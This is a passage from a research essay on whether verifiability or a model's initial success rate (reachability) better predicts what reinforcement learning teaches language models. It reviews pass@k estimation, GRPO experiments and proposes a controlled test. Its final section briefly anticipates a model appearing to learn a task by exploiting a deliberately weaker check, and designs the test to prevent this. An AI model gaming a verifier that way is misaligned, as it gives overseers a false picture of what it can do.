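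A forecast therefore has to include an estimate of how fast priors will improve. Suppose p is one in a billion and the budget is a million attempts. Then p has to rise by a factor of 1,000 before the learner can expect one success. That takes three years if p grows tenfold each year and ten years if it doubles each year, even though the check is the same in both cases.

Published forecasts can leave out the need for a first success. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, had language models rate 17,951 job tasks for how feasible it would be to train AI on them. Tasks that need a physical body scored zero. The others received scores from 1 to 10 on eight properties, including how someone could verify the result and whether a computer could simulate the setting. Data entry scored highest, at 76 out of 100.

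None of the eight properties is a measured success rate. The raters had to assume that training would begin with a pre-trained model, so their marks may allow somewhat for priors, but nobody can tell how much. A single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation in the eight marks, which makes it hard to separate the contribution of verification from the rest. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink present the index as a guide to where pressure on jobs may concentrate, a more modest use than predicting when AI will learn a task.

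### Twelve models and one research task

Ratings of verifiability may depend on what AI can already do. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a strong correlation across tasks between how accurately language models solve problems and how accurately they verify solutions. A rating based on how well today's models can check a task may therefore partly measure how well those models can do it.

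An AI safety researcher ran into a related problem in 2026, after asking 12 language models of different ages to reproduce a published experiment. In the experiment, two programs debate which digit a handwritten image shows. One argues for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they take turns revealing pixels. A small neural network picks the winner from only six pixels. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and gave each model three attempts.

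GPT-3 soon lost track of the task. GPT-4 built neither the judge nor the debate correctly. The model o1 produced a real debate in one of its three attempts, and its successor o3 came close but made subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the two debaters cooperate. Most attempts by GPT-5 and its successors substantially reproduced the experiment. On a pass/fail test, the ability would have seemed to appear suddenly with GPT-5, but the number of requirements the models met had been rising since GPT-3.5, about three years earlier.

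The researcher argues that in 2023 the task would have looked impossible to train on with a verifier because the attempts were so bad that their scores would have differed little, not because of the task itself. The results partly undercut this argument, since scores on the list did show some progress among the early models. But GRPO compares attempts by the same model, and three bad attempts by GPT-3.5 might well have earned similar scores.

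When people call a task verifiable, they may therefore mean either that a check can tell good solutions from bad ones or that it can tell apart the attempts a particular model makes today. If they mean the latter, the original thesis is already partly circular, because a task will start to look verifiable once AI begins to make progress on it. As with reachability, researchers can avoid this circularity by writing the check and trying it on a prepared set of correct and flawed solutions before any model attempts the task.

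The test covered only one task, with a few attempts per model. The newer models may also have learned about the experiment from their training data, since its description appeared in 2018. Nobody trained the models on the 14 requirements, so the test doesn't show that reinforcement learning with that score would have worked in 2023.

### Tasks already within range

A defender can accept most of these points and reply that the thesis compares only tasks already within the model's range. Developers have little reason to spend their budget on tasks the model has no hope of solving. The training set in *LegoEnv* (2026), for instance, had 1,516 simulated tasks. A teacher model had solved 1,296 of them in one to six of eight attempts, and the other 220, which it had never solved, were used for exploration. Once developers have selected tasks this way, the quality of the check may well be the main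 remaining difference between them. The experiments by Rad and colleagues support this narrower claim.

Even within that range, a good check may not be enough to teach a broad skill. The model in *LegoEnv* kept earning more reward on its training tasks, but its pass rate on separate tests rose only from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3%, and the gains were not statistically significant. One possible reason is that *LegoEnv* selected tasks by the teacher's success rate, while whether a task is within reach depends on the model being trained.

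If developers leave out most tasks with p near zero, reachability will vary little among the tasks that remain and will seem unimportant, even if it matters most across all tasks. Past training successes therefore can't confirm Karpathy's claim that verifiability is the most predictive feature of a task.

People usually apply the thesis to tasks that AI can't do yet. The defender's version doesn't cover many of these tasks, so a forecast for them depends on when p will become high enough for training to begin.

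## Can reachability be measured before training, and does it predict what is learned?

Researchers can estimate a model's success rate before training by sampling attempts and running them through the verifier. These estimates predict the results of training fairly well when successes are common enough to be counted. They are least reliable when the success rate is tiny, which is also when a first success is uncertain.

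### Counting successes

If c of a model's n attempts at a problem pass, the simplest estimate of p is c/n. Putting that estimate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a value for pass@k that is too low on average, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows in simulations. Researchers usually use an estimator that Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced in 2021:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

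Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. If p is 0.1 and the model makes ten attempts, the true pass@10 is 65%. This estimator averages 65%, while the simpler method averages 49%.

When every attempt fails, the estimate is 0 for any k up to n, but p may still be above zero. A model with success probability p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives

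p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If p, the chance of success on each attempt, were above about 3/n, a run of n failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The value of 3/n is about 4.7% for 64 attempts, 1.2% for 256 and 0.03% for 10,000.

A success rate below the 4.7% limit can still be high enough for learning. A model with a success rate of p = 3% would fail 64 attempts in a row about 14% of the time, yet 39% of its GRPO groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success.

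### Forecasting from too few attempts

Since large samples take a lot of compute, researchers have tried to forecast pass@k for k far above the number of attempts they made per problem. A simple case shows why this is difficult. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of many problems and passes half of them. It might have a 50% chance of solving every problem, in which case its pass@10 is 99.9%. Or it might always solve half the problems and never solve the rest, in which case its pass@10 is 50%. Testing the model on more problems, with one attempt each, can't distinguish these cases.

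*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves a general version of this result. With n attempts per problem, the success counts determine average pass@k only up to k = n, apart from some special cases. Singh and Singh also used public records of 10,000 attempts per problem to calculate what 16 attempts per problem could have revealed. Even with an unlimited number of similar problems, the failure rate at k = 1,000 would have remained uncertain by a factor of 1.5 to more than 2,600, depending on the model and test. With 64 attempts per problem, the uncertainty on the mathematics problems fell to about 3%.

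A forecast can be more precise if it assumes a particular distribution of p across problems. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several such methods, using between 10 and 1,000 sampled attempts and checking the forecasts against 10,000 attempts per problem. Fitting a straight line on logarithmic scales worked badly and often predicted pass rates above 100%. The most accurate method assumed that success rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of smooth curves, and sampled more attempts on the harder problems.

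The Beta assumption can still miss an isolated hard problem. In one of Singh and Singh's examples, a model solved one grade-school mathematics problem in only 13 of 10,000 attempts and every other problem more than a fifth of the time. With one method of smoothing the measured rates, the Beta forecast understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85. A smooth curve that fits 126 easy problems assigns almost no probability to a very hard one, which is the kind of problem for which a forecast of reachability would be useful.

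Other methods are designed to estimate the probability of a rare event without waiting for it to happen. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often random inputs cause a small model to produce a particular rare output. Searching for inputs that trigger the output, then correcting for the search, gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both methods were better than plain sampling. But these methods estimate a probability across random inputs, while reachability concerns many random attempts at one fixed problem, so they would need to be adapted and tested again.

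### Two operations on five digits

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) measured success rates before training and then gave every model the same reinforcement learning. The task uses two operations on a string of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end. G adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 47215 gives 72154 and then 02154. Each problem asks for two to four operations, including at least one F and one G, and an attempt passes only if every intermediate string is correct.

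Qu took three language models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters and made several versions of each by training it on worked examples. Some versions were trained only on F, and others on F and G separately, without any examples that combined them. Qu also made versions of both kinds with 100 or 300 extra examples of mixed sequences. Each version made 64 attempts at each of 150 new problems. Qu then trained each version for 150 GRPO updates in three separate runs and averaged the results.

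| Model | Training before reinforcement learning | Pass@1 before | Pass@64 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G, 100 mixed examples | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G, 300 mixed examples | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F only, 300 mixed examples | 0.3% | 3.3% | 17.2% | 37.6% |
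| Gemma-3-1B | F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | F and G, 100 mixed examples | 54.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | F and G, 300 mixed examples | 96.0% | 98.7% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | F only, 300 mixed examples | 0.1% | 2.0% | 23.4% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | F and G, 100 mixed examples | 4.6% | 7.3% | 31.1% | 32.2% |
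| Qwen2.5-1.5B | F and G, 300 mixed examples | 19.2% | 53.3% | 86.8% | 97.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | F only, 300 mixed examples | 0.5% | 9.3% | 39.9% | 55.1% |

The versions that learned only F, with either no mixed examples or 100, scored zero before and after in all three models.

The versions that had learned F and G separately could perform each operation almost perfectly, but none of them solved a mixed problem in 9,600 attempts. Reinforcement learning left two of the three at zero and raised the third, Gemma, to 47.6%. Qu found in Gemma's training logs that, before reinforcement learning, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts.

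The test set was too small to reliably detect successes this rare. If a model can solve 0.3% of problems in 64 attempts, a random set of 150 problems will contain none of those it can solve about 64% of the time, compared with about 5% for a set of 1,000. Qu looked for this explanation only after seeing the result, but the six successes are separate evidence because they came before the training. Finding no successes for the two Qwen models on their training problems would strengthen the explanation.

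Apart from Gemma, the measurements predicted the results very well. Of the 18 versions, nine solved no test problems before reinforcement learning, and eight of those stayed at zero afterwards. The other nine all improved. Their ranking by pass@64 before reinforcement learning matched their ranking by pass@1 afterwards, except that the two lowest swapped places.

These zeros predicted what the model would learn much better than the 256 failures per problem in the *AuXSpec* experiment, where practice on other problems could help. Qu's zeros covered a whole family of problems, so in most cases the model had no related successes to learn from.

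Qu had also expected mastery of the separate operations to help predict whether training would work. Mastery wasn't enough to make training work, as the two Qwen models show, and a model didn't need to demonstrate it on a separate test to improve. The versions trained on F and 300 mixed examples almost never performed G correctly on its own, but they used it in some complete solutions and then improved. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that testing the separate skills improves predictions beyond what the measured success rate provides.

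The mixed examples did work better for versions that could already perform both operations. With 100 mixed examples, every version that could already perform F and G solved some problems, while every version that could perform only F still solved none.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found a similar pattern with chains of four operations chosen from 21. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3%. Training on worked examples of chains brought the model to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised that to about 50%.

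### Choosing a starting point

Developers often train a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, and then have to choose which version to continue with. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether they could predict the best version to choose. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, used more than a million GPU hours, and tested the models on seven sets of mathematics problems.

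The version with the highest score before reinforcement learning was often not the best one afterwards. In one case, training on the same worked solutions eight times rather than twice gave a higher score before reinforcement learning but a lower one after it. Pass@64 predicted the final ranking better than pass@1 did. The table gives the correlation between each measure's ranking of the versions and their final ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

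| Model | What differed between versions | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Number of examples and repetitions | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | Number of examples and repetitions | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8B | Choice of examples | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | Choice of examples | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Pass@64 explained between 87% and 98% of the variation in final scores in three of the four comparisons. It explained only 57% in the fourth, where the number of examples and repetitions differed for Mistral.

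An experiment in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) suggests why several attempts at a problem reveal more than a single attempt does. A small model did arithmetic with 11 symbols in place of the numbers 0 to 10. Some problems gave the starting number and asked for the result, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One version had learned only to work forwards through the steps. Another had learned to work both forwards and backwards, and chose between them at random.

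On problems with six to nine steps, the forwards-only version initially scored 57.0%, against 47.0% for the version with two methods. After reinforcement learning, the forwards-only version scored 58.3%, while the version with two methods scored 95.7% because it had learned which method suited which problem. Before a model learns this, a single attempt often uses the wrong method, so pass@1 understates what the model can do. Over many attempts, it will almost certainly try both methods.

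Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found that success rates also help predict results across different stages of a model's early training. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch, saved copies along the way and applied reinforcement learning to each. Copies with a higher pass@k beforehand generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. Some runs from the earliest copies failed to improve, however, and the paper reports scores only from the runs that improved, so a forecast would also have to include the risk of failure.

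Both studies compare different starting points for the same kind of task. The verifiability thesis is about which of several tasks a given model learns first, and a measure that predicts the best starting point well may not predict this well. Kang and colleagues also left a Qwen3 model out of the correlations because its final scores hardly differed between versions, so there was little to predict.

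### Equal success rates, different results

Two problems with the same p can respond very differently to the same training. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) gives an example from a 2024 mathematics contest. A base model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved the first in 105 of 128 attempts and the second in none.

If p alone determined the result, about 5% of the 1,060 problems in that comparison should have fallen outside the range Yang calculated for chance variation, but 38% did.

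Yang's explanation is that it matters how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose training squares the probability of every answer, then multiplies the correct answer's by five because it earns a reward, and finally rescales everything to add up to 1. On both of the following problems, the model starts with a 10% chance of being right:

- On one problem, the other 90% goes to a single tempting mistake. The correct answer gets 5 × 0.1² = 0.05 and the mistake gets 0.9² = 0.81, so the chance of success falls to 0.05/0.86, or about 6%.
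- On the other, the 90% is spread evenly over 90 different mistakes. Together they get 90 × 0.01² = 0.009, so the chance of success rises to 0.05/0.059, or about 85%.

A rare success on a problem with one common wrong answer may therefore disappear during training. In Yang's data, this happened to 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve, and the trained model kept repeating the same wrong answer. But most problems that the base model solved only once in 128 or 256 attempts became easier, typically by a factor of two to seven. So p predicts results better for a large set of problems than for a single one, and recording how often the most common wrong answer appears might improve the prediction.

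### New abilities or existing ones?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, a task that the model never solves before training will usually remain unsolved afterwards. The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with trained ones on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and overtook them. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On another test, a base model solved nearly every problem that its trained version solved.

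Lucky guesses could have produced this result, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. On a grade-school test, the base model solved 25 problems at least once but less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one solution was valid throughout.

They also calculated how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model, token by token, and found that the solutions resembled the base model's typical writing. This evidence is weaker because it covers only two problems, and because a text can look typical while being very unlikely as a whole. If the base model gives each token of a 500-token solution a probability of 5/6, it will write that exact solution about once in 4 × 10³⁹ attempts. Reachability depends on the total probability of all correct solutions, and the probability of one solution is very little evidence of that total.

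Later work has confirmed part of the finding, though the effect is smaller and less general than it first seemed. Yang tested nine public models at ordinary length limits, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, and found good statistical evidence in only one case that the base model overtook the trained one. That evidence disappeared after a correction for the number of comparisons. With a longer limit and 1,060 new problems, two small models fell behind their base model by about two percentage points at 128 attempts, but two larger ones did not.

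Results from small tests can easily mislead. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised a model's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and concludes that reinforcement learning finds essentially no new solutions. Those pass@64 figures match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so if the test had only 30 problems, the whole decline comes from one of them.

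In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that models can learn new skills by combining old ones. They taught a model some functions that transform strings and then used reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions. The model learned combinations it had never seen, including some of more than two functions. Training it to predict the next token on the same data did not have this effect. Yuan and colleagues suggest that Yue's result holds only for tasks on which the base model already has a decent pass@k, which leaves little for training to add.

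Krishnamurthy and colleagues found the opposite in their symbol arithmetic. A model that could solve the separate parts did not learn to chain them unless it had first seen worked examples of two-part chains. They note the conflict with Yuan's result but don't explain it. The need for a first success could explain it, since Yuan trained on chains of two functions and Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained on chains of three to five parts. A model that makes each connection correctly 5% of the time completes a two-part chain, which has one connection, once in 20 attempts on average. It completes a five-part chain, which has four, once in 160,000.

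Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a copy of their model saved after it had trained on 4 billion tokens of text. Pass@1 on grade-school mathematics rose from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 rose as well. Pass@32 fell only when they had first trained the model on worked solutions, so they attribute the narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw to that earlier training. But they measured only up to 32 attempts, and narrowing can appear later. When Yang applied GRPO directly to a different base model, the trained versions fell behind it only at about 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096.

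In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model on an invented system of rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew everything it had learned beforehand. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Because the original model solved them rarely rather than never, the result can be interpreted as either a new strategy or an old one that the model had been very unlikely to use.

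Sampling can't settle that disagreement because it can't distinguish a tiny success probability p from zero. Qu therefore suggests asking what training can do from a particular starting point.

### What a measured success rate can hide

A pass doesn't always reflect an ability that training can strengthen. In the symbol arithmetic, every answer is one of 11 symbols, so a random guess is right about 9% of the time. The version that could only work forwards scored 10.7% on the long problems that asked for the starting number. Guessing alone would give it a pass@64 of 99.8%, enough to make these problems look easily within reach. Reinforcement learning raised its score only to 11.0%. Using tasks with long answers avoids most of this problem, as does reading a sample of the successful attempts, which Yue and colleagues did.

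The success rate also depends on the prompt and on the length limit, which had held back one of Verma's runs. Bansal and colleagues needed eight worked examples in the prompt to test their early models, which couldn't follow instructions reliably, but none for the trained models. In Yang's tests on programming problems, two trained models beat their base model on a single attempt when answers could be 8,000 tokens long, but both did worse than the base model when the limit was 2,000. A success rate measured with one prompt and length limit may therefore be wrong for a training run that uses different ones.

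It is also unclear how far these results apply to the most capable systems. The largest model for which these studies report results after reinforcement learning had 32 billion parameters, and the cleanest results come from models with fewer than two billion doing invented tasks. Invented tasks have a known list of operations and a perfect check, but most real tasks have neither. A large model may also have several ways of solving a real task that a researcher wouldn't think to test.

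### A fair test

To test the thesis itself, researchers would have to keep the model and budget fixed and compare many tasks. They might choose 40 tasks, from ones the model solves half the time to ones it has never solved. They would give each task two automatic checks, one accurate and one deliberately made worse, to vary the check while keeping p the same, as Rad and colleagues did.

Before training, the researchers would measure p on the training problems, using the same prompts, length limits and sampling settings as the training run. They would also measure J, the quality of each check, on the model's own attempts. Testing many problems is better than making a huge number of attempts at a few. Yang calculated that about a million attempts would detect one real difference between a base model and a trained one 88% of the time if spread over 4,000 problems, but only 49% if spread over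 1,000.

The researchers would then publish three forecasts of the order in which the model will learn the tasks, one based on the quality of the check alone, one on p alone, and one on both. They would then train a fresh copy of the model on each task with each check and record how many attempts it needed to reach a 50% success rate on new problems. The accurate check would score the new problems in every case, so that a model couldn't appear to have learned a task by exploiting the less accurate check. The best forecast would be the one closest to the order in which the tasks were actually learned.

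Running each of 40 tasks three times with each of two checks would require 240 runs. The reinforcement learning runs by Krishnamurthy and colleagues took two to three hours each on one to four graphics processors. At that rate, 240 runs would take 20 to 30 days one after another, which is feasible for a university laboratory. Training one more copy on all the tasks together would show to what extent practice on some tasks changes the order for the rest.

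Tasks on which the forecasts disagree would be the most informative. Suppose the model solves one task 20% of the time, but the check misjudges a quarter of correct attempts and a quarter of incorrect ones. It solves another task 2% of the time, with a perfect check. A forecast based on the check alone ranks the second task higher. According to Rad and colleagues' formula for learning speed under GRPO, the model should at first improve about ten times as fast on the first task.
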